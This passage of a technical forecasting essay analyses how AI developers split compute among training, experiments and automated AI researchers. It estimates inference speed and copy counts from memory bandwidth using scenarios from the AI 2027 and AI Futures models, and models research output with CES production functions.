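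It does not explain the later shift in Dean's table, where experiments go from 2.3 times the compute of AI researchers in early 2027 to 5.8 times in late 2027. With fixed exponents, the best split would stay the same once AI did all the work. Dean's shift makes sense if labour and experiments are poor substitutes for each other. Better software then produces more research labour from each chip, so experiments become the scarcer input and their best share of the compute grows.

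Timing makes the rule harder to apply to training. A developer that only wanted the best model at the end of the year would spend the first months entirely on experiments, then switch every chip to one training run that used all the results. Real developers release models throughout the year and need a current one to do the research, so they run experiments and training at the same time. A modeller can set the training share from the size and length of the planned runs. For example, one run a year that uses half the chips for four months takes a sixth of the year's compute.

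### The 5 per cent rule in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model divides compute between training, experiments and automated coders in fixed percentages. Its first major milestone, the automated coder, is an AI system that could replace a developer's entire coding staff and do as much work as they would without AI, using at most 5 per cent of the developer's compute.

Because of the limit, whether an AI system counts as an automated coder depends partly on how much compute it needs to run. At the end of 2025, 5 per cent of OpenAI's compute was about 85,000 H100-equivalents. A system that could write all of OpenAI's code but needed 170,000 H100-equivalents to keep up with the human staff would not yet qualify. It would qualify once better software had halved the compute it needed. Without the limit, a developer could reach the milestone earlier by taking chips away from experiments, and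 the model would overestimate how much automation had sped up research.

The 5 per cent is an assumption, like Dean's 6 per cent, and it covers only coding. The model's developers did not calculate the best split, partly because they expected other refinements to matter more. They suggested checking a fixed split by working out how many extra experiment chips would make up for losing one chip that runs AI. At the best split, the number is one. With the exponents from the example above, it is 2.9 for Dean's late-2027 split, which suggests too few AI researchers, but total output is only 9 per cent below its maximum.

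### Customers compete for the same chips

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it gave unusually detailed figures on its use of compute. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27 per cent of that went on serving paying customers, down from 44 per cent a year earlier. At least 66 per cent went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models, and the rest went on free access.

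For 2026, Dean guessed 28 per cent for customers and 70 per cent for training, research and synthetic data, which was about right as a broad division. The filing does not break down the 66 per cent, so it cannot be used to check his figures for experiments or AI researchers.

Anthropic says that it runs its compute as one shared pool and that customers want more than it can supply. It could therefore sell more if it did less research, and the sales would be lucrative. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion in revenue from $2.4 billion of compute for paying customers, or almost $7 per dollar of compute. Dean's scenario requires about the same ratio in 2027, when the leading company earns $140 billion on roughly $20 billion of customer compute. Anthropic's results suggest that a company could fund itself while giving customers as small a share of its compute as Dean assumes, at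 least while chips are scarce enough to keep prices high.

Revenue also pays for later hardware. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so moving a chip from serving customers to research speeds up research now but leaves less money for chips a year or more later. A model with fixed shares and a separate hardware forecast leaves out this trade-off. *GATE* comes closer to capturing it, because its simulation determines investment and the split between training and inference together.

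Customers' demand may also grow too fast for their share of the hardware to keep falling. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens people use grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. A developer that met all of this demand with the same models would have to triple its customers' share in a year, from 27 per cent to about 80 per cent in Anthropic's case. Epoch AI instead expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. The comparison is rough because the token counts mix models of very different sizes.

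The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research and training seems to have fallen in 2025. Epoch AI reports that R&D compute spending was projected to reach about $9 billion that year, and puts the total compute budget at about $17 billion. R&D would then have taken a little over half, compared with about three quarters in 2024, though the $9 billion was a projection and may not cover exactly the same costs as the $17 billion.

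Since the two companies moved in opposite directions, a modeller should try a range of customer shares. If customers use 15 per cent of a developer's fleet, the developer has 85 per cent left for its own work, about one and a half times the 55 per cent it would have if customers used 45 per cent. That difference equals roughly four months of growth at Dean's rate of 3.4 times a year.

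## From memory bandwidth to the number and speed of AI researchers

A developer that has set chips aside for AI researchers can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. The hardware Dean assigns to them in early 2027 could run 1.8 million copies at 45 tokens a second or, on his assumptions, 4,000 copies at about 1,350 tokens a second. The chips' memory bandwidth largely determines which combinations of number and speed are possible.

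### Why every token means rereading the model

A language model consists of layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers that represent the current token by large tables of weights. An H100 has only 50 MB of fast cache on the die, while a single layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.75 GB. The chip therefore fetches part of a layer from HBM, uses it and overwrites it with the next part. By the time it finishes the last layer, it has overwritten the first, so it has to fetch all the weights again for the next token.

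Each layer also compares the new token with the earlier text. For every earlier token, the KV cache stores a key, which determines how relevant that token is to the new one, and a value, which is the information it contributes. The chip doesn't have to recalculate the stored keys and values, but it still has to read all of them for each new token.

Copies of the same model can share each reading of the weights but not the caches, because each copy works on its own text. To write one token for each of *n* copies, the chip reads the weights once and *n* caches, which gives

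*tokens a second per copy = B / (W + n × K)*

where B is the memory bandwidth of the chips that serve the group of copies, W is the size of the weights in bytes and K is the size of one copy's cache.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) reports that Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, has 244 GB of weights and a cache that grows by 360 KB with every token. Suppose the model runs on eight H100s, which together have 640 GB of memory and 26.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

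| Copies | Tokens a second per copy, 1,000 tokens of text | Tokens a second per copy, 100,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 94 |
| 10 | 107 | 44 |
| 100 | 94 | does not fit in memory |

With short texts, each of a hundred copies runs almost as fast as a single copy would alone. With long texts, the caches take up more memory than the weights once there are seven copies, and each further copy slows down all the others. The eight chips produce 9,400 tokens a second in total for a hundred copies with short texts, but only 440 for ten copies with long ones.

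Tests show the same pattern. In one by Zhuang and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), the cost per token fell by a factor of 2.6 when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. It would have fallen by a factor of 6 if reading the weights had been the only cost. The formula gives 2.6 if each request adds about 4 per cent of the cost of reading the weights.

### Memory capacity, processing and delay

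The weights and all the caches must also fit in memory. When memory is full, the chip reads all of it for every token, which takes an H100 about 24 milliseconds (80 GB at 3.3 TB/s), so copies run at about 41 tokens a second. At higher speeds the chip cannot read its whole memory for each token, so, as Erdil points out, extra capacity would not help. Memory capacity therefore limits the number of copies a chip can run mainly when those copies are slow.

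The processing rate is another limit, because each additional copy adds arithmetic but does not require more reading of weights. A chip can calculate while it reads, so the slower of the two determines the time per token.

Delay between chips matters most to a developer that wants each copy to run fast. It can split every layer across several chips so that each reads only part of the weights. But each chip then has only part of the result, and the chips must exchange their parts before the next multiplication. A standard layer needs four such exchanges. In Erdil's simplest model, the delay is

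*delay per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1)*

where N is the number of chips. The formula assumes that a message takes one microsecond to reach a neighbouring chip, about the best that Nvidia's communication software can do. It contains a square root because an efficient split cuts each table of weights both lengthwise and crosswise, so that only about √N chips take part in each exchange.

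Here is the formula applied to Llama 3 70B for a short text. This Meta model has 80 layers and 140 GB of weights.

| H100 chips | Reading the weights | Exchanges between chips | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, adding more chips causes more delay than it saves in reading time, so the model slows down no matter how much the developer is willing to pay.

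Erdil derives two rules of thumb from the best point in this trade-off. Top speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters and rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Measurements of Google's PaLM models fit the rule for size. The largest model had 540 billion parameters, 68 times as many as the smallest, and took 32 milliseconds per token instead of 4. That is 8 times as long, close to the square root of 68, which is 8.2. Groq's chips had 24 times the memory bandwidth of the H100 but ran models only two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia service, which is roughly in line with the cube root of 24, or 2.9.

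Doubling every chip's bandwidth raises the top speed of a single copy by about 26 per cent. The developer could instead keep the speed the same and run at least twice as many copies, provided that processing and memory capacity keep up. Growth in bandwidth can therefore increase the number of AI researchers much faster than it increases their top speed.

Together, the limits give

*time per token = delay + the longer of reading time and calculating time*

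with the condition that everything fits in memory.

### The calculation in AI 2027

Dean applies the bandwidth formula to an imagined inference chip for 2027. It has 720 TB/s of bandwidth, 17.8 TB of memory and as much silicon as 60 H100s. It runs a model with 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 TB at 4 bits each. Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches, enough for 440 copies of the model at about 25 GB each. He assumes that each copy's cache holds 20,000 tokens of text on average.

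With 440 copies, the chip reads 16 TB per token and each copy runs at 45 tokens a second. To get faster copies, Dean spreads the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies, each at about 1,350 tokens a second.

Dean's published figure for early 2027, 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips, lies between these extremes. He doesn't say how the copies are divided among the chips, but groups of four chips, with 300 copies per group, reproduce the figure. Four chips have 2,880 TB/s of bandwidth, and the weights and 300 caches come to 12.5 TB, so each copy gets 230 tokens a second. The 4,000 chips make 1,000 such groups, or 300,000 copies.

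| Arrangement | Data read per token | Tokens a second per copy | Copies on 4,000 chips | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip, 440 copies | 16 TB | 45 | 1,760,000 | 79 million |
| 4 chips, 300 copies | 12.5 TB | 230 | 300,000 | 69 million |
| 10 chips, 10 copies | 5.25 TB | about 1,350 | 4,000 | 5 million |

Moving from the first row to the second reduces total output by only an eighth and makes each copy five times as fast. The next step makes copies six times as fast but reduces total output by more than 90 per cent, because each group now reads 5 TB of weights to write just ten tokens. Dean calls his choice of the middle a naive guess that the developer would value the number of copies and their speed about equally.

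### Whether the imagined chips could do it

Dean's calculation covers bandwidth and memory capacity. He did not publish the checks that follow, which apply the other two limits to his figures.

At two operations per parameter, each token takes 2 × 10¹³ operations, so 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second each would need about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. Dean's budget of 400,000 H100-equivalents provides 4 × 10²⁰ at 16 bits, less than a third of that. Chips that calculate four times as fast with 4-bit numbers would provide 1.6 × 10²¹, so the AI researchers would need 86 per cent of the theoretical peak. Real chips rarely sustain that much. At 65 per cent of the peak, processing would limit each copy to about 170 tokens a second, so it may be a tighter limit than memory bandwidth.

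The model's precision is unclear because Dean calculates with 4-bit weights in the text but lists the model as 8-bit in his table. At 8 bits, the weights take up 10 TB, and reading them would cut the speed to 165 tokens a second. The chips would also calculate half as fast, so even at peak they could support only about 130.

The 25 GB cache also depends on a tenfold saving in memory. Dean's model has 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide. If every layer stored a full key and a full value for each of the 20,000 tokens at 4 bits per number, each copy would need a 250 GB cache, and the 300 copies would need 75 TB, more than the four chips hold. Designers can shrink the cache by letting groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier text, share keys and values. According to Erdil, leading open models do this in groups of 4 to 12, so a tenfold saving is realistic.

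Communication delay is a bigger problem for the fast copies. With 250 layers and four exchanges in each, the chips must communicate 1,000 times per token. Under Erdil's formula, this communication adds 2 milliseconds per token with four chips, which would lower the speed from 230 to about 160 tokens a second. With ten chips, it adds 4.3 milliseconds to a reading time of 0.7 milliseconds, so the copies would run at about 200 tokens a second instead of 1,350.

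Both results treat Dean's chip as a single device with no internal communication delays. If it were really a hundred dies with 7.2 TB/s each and the usual delays between them, the model could not exceed about 40 tokens a second, however it was arranged across the dies. Dean says he did not fully consider communication between chips but is fairly confident that it would not change his results much. His confidence is justified at the fast end of his range only if each exchange takes far less than a microsecond.

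The forecast also depends on whether the specialised chip is built, because that chip has twice the H100's bandwidth relative to its processing. If the developer's 400,000 H100-equivalents were Nvidia B200s instead, it would have about 1.3 million TB/s of bandwidth rather than 2.9 million. The caches of 300,000 copies add up to 7,500 TB, so the chips could read them at most 170 times a second, even if reading the weights took no time. The developer would have to run the copies more slowly or run fewer of them.

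### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of these calculations assume a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, large parts of each layer consist of many blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token.

This changes the calculating time and the reading time differently. Calculating time always falls, because it depends on the parameters in use. Reading time depends on how many copies the chips serve together, because different copies need different experts. If each token uses a fraction 1/*s* of the experts, chosen at random, a group of *n* copies will on average need

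*share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)ⁿ*

If one expert in 32 is active, a single copy reads 3 per cent of the experts, ten copies together read 27 per cent and a hundred read 96 per cent. A large group therefore reads almost the whole model for each token but does only a small part of the arithmetic.

Dean avoids this complication by expressing the model's size in "dense-equivalent" parameters. But a modeller needs both the total and the active parameter counts, because no dense model matches a mixture of experts in both how much it reads from memory and how much it calculates. If his 10 trillion is the total and one parameter in 32 is active, the demand for processing falls from 86 per cent of the 4-bit peak to less than 3 per cent, and bandwidth is clearly the limit again. If 10 trillion is the active count, as when he first derives it from training compute, the total must be larger. With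 40 trillion parameters in total, four chips would read 27.5 TB per token and serve 300 copies at 105 tokens a second.

### Several tokens from one reading

Speculative decoding lets a large model generate more than one token each time it reads its weights from memory. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. It keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. The resulting text is guaranteed to have the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

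If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *α* and the small model drafts *γ* tokens at a time, Erdil puts the average gain per pass at

*V = (1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)*

tokens. In his tests on Llama models, *α* was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. With *α* = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, V is 2.95. If drafting each token takes 5 per cent as long as a pass of the large model, the whole cycle takes 1.2 times as long as one pass, and the text appears about 2.5 times as fast.

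In the formula, speculative decoding multiplies the speed by roughly V, but the large model checks four tokens for every 2.95 written, so it does 1.36 times as much arithmetic per token written. In Dean's arrangement, that would raise the processing required from 86 to 117 per cent of the 4-bit peak. Speculative decoding helps when processors would otherwise be idle while data loads, and in theory Dean's would have little idle time.

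### Longer texts and smaller caches

The cache grows in proportion to the text. If Dean's AI researchers worked with 128,000 tokens instead of 20,000, each cache would take 160 GB, and the 300 copies on four chips would slow from 230 to 54 tokens a second. AI agents that work on one project for hours easily accumulate this much text, since they have to keep track of code, results and their own earlier steps. Epoch AI notes that coding sessions often reach several hundred thousand tokens.

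Designers have responded with models that store less. Kimi K2.6 compresses its keys and values, which requires more arithmetic, and needs about 33 KB per token of text. Dean's model needs 1.25 MB, almost 40 times as much, though it is also much larger. With caches as small as Kimi's, Dean's four chips could read all the data for 300 copies more than 500 times a second. Processing speed, even at the chips' 4-bit peak, would then limit the copies to about 270 tokens a second each, and a modeller who forecast the number of AI researchers from bandwidth would be using the wrong input.

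Other models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, use full attention in only a quarter of their layers. The rest use a lighter method in which the work per token does not grow with the length of the text. Epoch AI looked for signs of such designs in closed models by measuring how long they took to read a prompt and start answering. Adding 10,000 tokens to the prompt delayed GPT-5.6 Sol's answer by 0.14 seconds at a length of 100,000 tokens and by 0.32 seconds at a million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the delay was 0.13 seconds at both lengths. The test covers reading rather than writing, so it doesn't reveal the size of the caches. But it suggests that two leading developers have made quite different design choices, so no single cache size will be right for every company.

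### What real racks deliver

Dean's imagined chip resembles Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, although that is a rack of 72 chips. Each rack has 576 TB/s of bandwidth and 13.4 TB of memory, and Nvidia had sold about 27,000 by the end of 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated how many tokens such racks could produce with Kimi K2.6.

The weights take up 500 GB at 4 bits, and reading them takes 0.87 milliseconds per token. A request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output has an average cache of about 280 MB, so reading each copy's cache adds only 0.0005 milliseconds. Bandwidth alone would therefore allow very large groups of copies. But the rack also has to process the input, which keeps the processors busy for a millisecond per request. When it processes the input of some requests while generating the output of others, processing becomes the limit at about 870 copies, or at 130 copies with 25,000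 tokens of input.

Epoch AI then compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. On average, the formulas overestimated performance fivefold, though by less at high output. They fit the tests best when Epoch AI assumed that the chips achieved 65 per cent of their peak processing rate and 30 per cent of their peak bandwidth, and added a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The bandwidth figure is so low partly because it includes communication between chips, which Epoch AI did not model separately. These corrections reduce the estimated output of a rack with the shorter requests from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

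With the same corrections, Dean's four-chip group would take 14.5 milliseconds to read its 12.5 TB, plus 5 milliseconds of delay, so each of the 300 copies would run at about 50 tokens a second. Speculative decoding might raise that to 125, which is also about the rate the chips' computing power would allow at 65 per cent of their 4-bit peak. Better software and chips may well close part of the gap by 2027, but the delay would probably be longer in a model with 250 layers.

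Input matters even more. Dean counts only the tokens that AI researchers write, but an agent also reads files, error messages and results. Epoch AI assumes 25 tokens of input for every token of output in typical coding work. If 80 per cent of the input is still in cache from earlier steps, a share that Epoch AI uses in a related cost estimate, the model processes five new tokens for each one it writes, which multiplies the arithmetic by six. Dean's 300,000 copies would then need five times the 4-bit peak, or would have to slow down to about 45 tokens a second. AI researchers that spend most of their tokens on long private reasoning would read less for each token they write, so the extra arithmetic could be smaller.

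Services in 2026 run at similar speeds. In spot checks, Epoch AI found about 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dean's figure of 230 tokens a second is four to seven times as high. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because companies set these speeds to serve many customers cheaply. A developer could run its own AI researchers faster at a higher cost per token.

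### Chips that keep the model on the die

Wafer-sized chips from Cerebras have already passed Dean's 230 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that uses them to run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. An independent measurement of another model, Kimi K2.6, shows how much the hardware contributes. According to VentureBeat (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. That was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest cloud service using GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia makes, and 23 times the median speed. These ratios put the fastest GPU service at about 146 tokens a second and a typical one at about 43.

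Cerebras (2026) explains how a large model runs on wafers that have very high bandwidth but hold only 44 GB each. Each wafer stores several complete layers, so the wafers pass a token's intermediate result from one to the next and do not have to combine partial results within a layer, as GPUs do. This avoids most of the exchanges in Erdil's delay formula.

But the weights of Dean's model alone would fill 114 wafers, and the caches of his 300,000 copies would fill another 170,000. At his price of $2 million to $3 million per wafer, the wafers for the caches would cost at least $340 billion, compared with $2.4 billion for his 4,000 inference chips. With caches as small as Kimi's, the copies would need only about 4,500 wafers, costing $9 billion to $13 billion. On-die memory therefore suits a limited number of fast copies with small caches, but it would be extremely expensive for hundreds of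 thousands of copies with large ones.

Nvidia now sells a similar product. Each Groq 3 LPX rack has 256 chips, each with 500 MB of on-die memory and 150 TB/s of bandwidth. The rack has 67 times the bandwidth of a GB200 rack but less than a hundredth of its memory. StorageReview reports a speed of 3,401 tokens a second with 100,000 tokens of text, though for a model with only 31 billion parameters, Gemma 4 31B. Nvidia designed the racks to work alongside racks of its Rubin GPUs, which have far more memory.

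A developer can also mix the two kinds of hardware. If a quarter of its AI researchers ran at 750 tokens a second and the rest at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed of about 54, the average would be close to Dean's 230. A few fast copies could then do the work that the others are waiting for. Models with a single serial speed can't represent this arrangement.

### From tokens to researchers

To use token counts in a model of research, the modeller must convert them into an amount of human work, which is the weakest step in the calculation. Dean assumes that people think at 10 words a second, so a copy that writes 230 tokens a second thinks about 20 times as fast as a person. By that measure, 300,000 copies match 6 million people working around the clock. AI 2027 nevertheless projects that research will go only four times as fast in that quarter, because it assumes that some thoughts contribute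 more than others and that each extra copy adds less than the one before.

No measurement has settled how many words per second people think, and many thoughts involve no words. The bigger problem is that a token of AI output may accomplish much more or much less than a word of human thought. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Epoch AI estimates that this included about a million tokens of output per employee per day. At 10 words a second, a person would need 21 hours to think the equivalent in words. By Dean's yardstick, AI would therefore be doing the work of more than two extra full-time colleagues for every employee, which is hard to believe.

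A more useful conversion divides the tokens the fleet writes in a day by the tokens an AI system needs to complete a researcher's day of work, including failed attempts. If an attempt takes 2 million tokens and half of the attempts succeed, a completed day of work takes 4 million tokens on average. Dean's fleet writes 6 trillion tokens a day, so it would complete 1.5 million researcher-days of work each day.

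| Tokens per finished researcher-day | Researcher-days of work finished each day |
|---|---|
| 400,000 | 15 million |
| 4 million | 1.5 million |
| 40 million | 150,000 |

The first row roughly matches Dean's yardstick, since eight hours at 10 words a second is about 400,000 tokens. The other rows are illustrative but not extreme. Apple reportedly allows some engineers $300 of AI use a day, enough for about 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7. The table also assumes that someone can tell which attempts succeeded. In research, checking this often requires an experiment, and some tasks will fail however many tokens the system uses.

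Increases in serial speed also produce smaller increases in research speed, because an AI researcher does more than write. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) compares the fast and standard versions of the model on knowledge-work tasks. The fast version finished them 5.6 times as quickly, although it can write up to 14 times as fast. If it wrote 14 times as fast throughout, about 12 per cent of the standard version's time went on activities that faster writing does not shorten, such as running programs, and those activities took up almost two thirds of the fast version's time. The vendor ran these tests itself, on tasks without long experiments.

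Research involves much longer waits. OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. Suppose the experiments take 12 hours and an AI researcher needs 2 hours at standard speed to analyse them and prepare the next batch. Writing 14 times as fast would cut the cycle from 14 hours to a little over 12, so the researcher would complete only about 15 per cent more cycles. OpenAI expects its fast service to allow several cycles in a working day, but that would also require shorter experiments.

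While one copy waits for a result, however, the developer can keep the chips busy by moving that copy's cache to cheaper memory and letting another copy write. The 300,000 copies in Dean's forecast are those writing at a given moment. If each AI researcher spent three quarters of its time waiting, the same hardware could support 1.2 million of them, each progressing at a quarter of the speed it would reach if it wrote continuously.

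## Combining research labour with experiment compute

The 300,000 AI researchers in Dean's forecast can write code and propose ideas, but most ideas need a trial training run before anyone knows whether they work. A model therefore needs a rule for what happens when research labour grows much faster than experiment compute. Suppose AI increases a developer's research labour a thousandfold while the chips for experiments stay the same. Research effort can also rise a thousandfold if labour is the only input, as in the calculations behind the dates in AI 2027, but it doesn't rise at all if experiment compute is the only input. Most modellers choose a rule between these extremes, and the choice can change the speed-up by a factor of ten or more.

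### Fixed proportions, Cobb-Douglas and CES

Let L be research labour and E experiment compute, both measured relative to their starting amounts, so that each begins at 1. The strictest rule assumes fixed proportions:

*output = the smaller of L and E*

If labour and compute cannot substitute for each other, every experiment needs a fixed amount of each. A developer that starts with the two in balance then gains nothing from adding labour alone.

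The Cobb-Douglas rule is the formula that gave the best split of chips earlier:

*output = Lᵃ × Eᵇ*

Every tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by 10ᵃ, however scarce compute is. With *a* = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour raises output 32-fold. Eth and Davidson's analysis and Kwa's model both use this rule.

The third rule, constant elasticity of substitution (CES), includes the other two as special or limiting cases:

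*output = [w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

Here *w* is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and the exponent *ρ* sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 / (1 − *ρ*). At an elasticity of 0.6, if the price of compute rises 10 per cent relative to labour, a cost-minimising developer uses about 6 per cent more labour per unit of compute. As the elasticity approaches 0, the formula becomes fixed proportions, and as it approaches 1, where *ρ* is 0, it becomes Cobb-Douglas.

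The table shows research output when labour grows and compute stays fixed. The two inputs have equal weights, so at the start, 1 per cent more of either raises output by about half a per cent in every column except the first.

| Labour | Fixed proportions | CES, elasticity 0.6 | CES, elasticity 0.87 | Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.8 | 13 | 32 |
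| 1 million times | 1 | 2.8 | 43 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.8 | 87 | no limit |

Below an elasticity of 1, *ρ* is negative, so L^ρ shrinks as labour grows. At an elasticity of 0.87, *ρ* is −0.155 and a thousandfold increase in labour reduces L^ρ from 1 to 0.34. The average of 1 and 0.34 is 0.67, and raising that to the power of 1/*ρ* gives 13. With unlimited labour, L^ρ falls to zero and leaves only the compute term:

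*ceiling = w^(1/ρ) × E*

With equal weights and the original compute, the ceiling is 87 if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.87, and 2.8 if it is 0.6. The ceiling rises in proportion to compute and does not depend on the amount of labour.

The last three columns are fairly close at ten times the labour and far apart at a thousand times, so experience with modest changes in staffing gives little guidance on which rule to use. Forethought argues that exponents between −0.2 and 0 give similar results as long as total labour is no more than about a thousand times the human contribution. But at a thousand times, the formula gives a speed-up of 10 for an exponent of −0.2 and 32 for an exponent of 0, so a year's research would take five weeks in the first case and less than two in the second.

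The weight on compute also matters more than its usual treatment suggests. Forethought considers it less important than the exponent and sets it to one half throughout. At an elasticity of 0.87, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 87 to 10, and reducing the weight to 0.3 raises the ceiling to about 2,400. Readers therefore cannot calculate a ceiling from a paper that reports only an elasticity.

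### The AI Futures Model's equation

The AI Futures Model calculates research effort in four steps. It adds up coding labour, reduces it because many coders work in parallel, combines it with experiment compute and multiplies the result by research taste.

Coding consists of many tasks, only some of which AI can do so far. For each task, the model adds the human coders assigned to it to the AI labour, which is the compute assigned multiplied by how efficiently AI does that task. It then combines the tasks with another CES formula, with an exponent of −2. This gives an elasticity of substitution of one third, so the tasks are poor substitutes for each other, and those left to people limit how much the others can add to coding output.

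Suppose AI can do half of the tasks in unlimited amounts. The human coders move to the other half, so each remaining task has twice as many people. Total coding labour rises by a factor of only 2.8 under the formula. It rises by a factor of 32 if AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and 1,000 if AI can do 99 per cent, so most of the increase comes when few tasks are left to automate.

Next, the model raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5 to get "serial coding labour". A hundred coders then count for only ten times as much as one. Large teams lose output because people duplicate each other's work, spend time coordinating and wait for others to finish parts they need. Experiment compute also has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65. One likely reason is that a researcher who runs ten experiments at once can't use the result of the first to design the second.

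The model joins the two to get experiment throughput, the rate at which the developer can carry out experiments:

*throughput = [w × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)*, with *ρ* = −0.155

Multiplying the number of coders by 1,000 multiplies serial coding labour, *L*, by 32, while experiment compute, *C*, stays the same. With *ρ* = −0.155, the labour term *L*^*ρ* falls from 1 to 0.585 and the compute term *C*^*ρ* stays at 1. Their equally weighted average is 0.793, and raising this to the power of 1/*ρ* gives a 4.5-fold increase in the combined input.

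| Change | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|
| 10 times the coders | 1.7 times |
| 1,000 times the coders | 4.5 times |
| 1 million times the coders | 13 times |
| 10 times the experiment compute | 2.0 times |
| 10 times both | 3.7 times |
| A tenth of the experiment compute | 0.45 times |

Diminishing returns to parallel work limit these results more than the ceiling does. Without diminishing returns, a thousand times as many coders would give 13 times the throughput instead of 4.5. With fixed compute, the ceiling is still 87 times the throughput, but the developer would need more than a trillion times as many coders to get halfway there. If experiment compute grows 3.4 times a year, the rate Dean forecasts for the leading company's whole fleet, the ceiling rises about 2.2 times a year.

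The equal weights are only for illustration. The model's developers set its constants from estimates of how research would change in hypothetical cases, such as a tenth of the experiment compute or unlimited coding labour. Their 90 per cent interval for research speed with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201, so the ceiling could stop most of the acceleration from coding or be almost irrelevant. The formula also keeps the same constants however much labour there is. An AI company with a huge supply of AI researchers might change its methods, for example by favouring ideas testable with small experiments. The model's developers left this out and allowed for it by judgement in their overall forecasts.

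### Why research taste multiplies the result

The last step multiplies throughput by research taste to get research effort. The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, meaning the second researcher gets 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments. A developer with a thousand times the coders and taste at the 99.9th percentile would have about 17 times (4.5 × 3.7) the research effort of one with the original coders and median taste. Because taste is outside the CES formula, it can still speed up research beyond the ceiling on throughput, and if compute stays fixed, nothing else can.

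Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, use the same separation to answer an objection based on Amdahl's law. The objection is that if a task takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than ten times as fast. They reply that AI could also choose much better experiments, which could more than double the rate of progress even if carrying out experiments took half of researchers' time and got no faster.

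The reply is correct if progress equals the number of experiments multiplied by the value of each. But research includes many other activities, such as keeping a large training run going when machines fail, and good ideas do not always make up for delays there, although multiplying by taste assumes that they do. A modeller who doubts this assumption could treat taste as part of labour inside the CES formula, and the ceiling would then apply to taste as well.

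A more detailed approach would simulate individual experiments. Lifland wrote such a model in early 2024, with a pool of possible experiments that differ in value and duration. In it, a team with a taste of 4 draws four experiments at random and runs the one with the highest expected progress per unit of time. This gives taste a concrete meaning, but Lifland did not find time to develop the model further.

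### Faster copies and extra copies

One coder working ten times as fast as usual can do ten separate jobs in the time one job used to take, and so can ten ordinary coders. But only the faster coder can finish a ten-day job in one day when each part depends on the one before. A faster copy of an AI system can therefore be worth more than the same amount of labour spread over extra copies.

The AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.5 suggests a simple way to include this:

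*serial labour = speed × copies^0.5*

Doubling the speed of every copy doubles serial labour, while doubling the number of copies multiplies it by only 1.4. Matching a doubling of speed would take four times as many copies. Here is the formula applied to the three ways of using the 4,000 chips in Dean's forecast.

| Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Total tokens a second | Serial labour (middle row = 100) |
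|---|---|---|---|
| 1,760,000 | 45 | 79 million | 47 |
| 300,000 | 230 | 69 million | 100 |
| 4,000 | 1,350 | 5 million | 68 |

The first arrangement produces the most text but provides less than half the serial labour of the second. This somewhat supports Dean's choice of the middle, which he called naive. The result depends on the chips reaching the speeds he assumes. With the communication delays that Erdil calculates, the fast copies would run at only about 200 tokens a second, and the last arrangement would be by far the worst.

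Memory bandwidth also affects the speed of research here, separately from the number of researchers. If a chip's bandwidth doubles and reading from memory takes nearly all the time per token, the same copies can run almost twice as fast, nearly doubling serial labour. Using the extra bandwidth to run twice as many copies would raise effective labour by only 41 per cent. Extra copies are the better use when each copy is near its top speed, because doubling the bandwidth then makes it only about 26 per cent faster.

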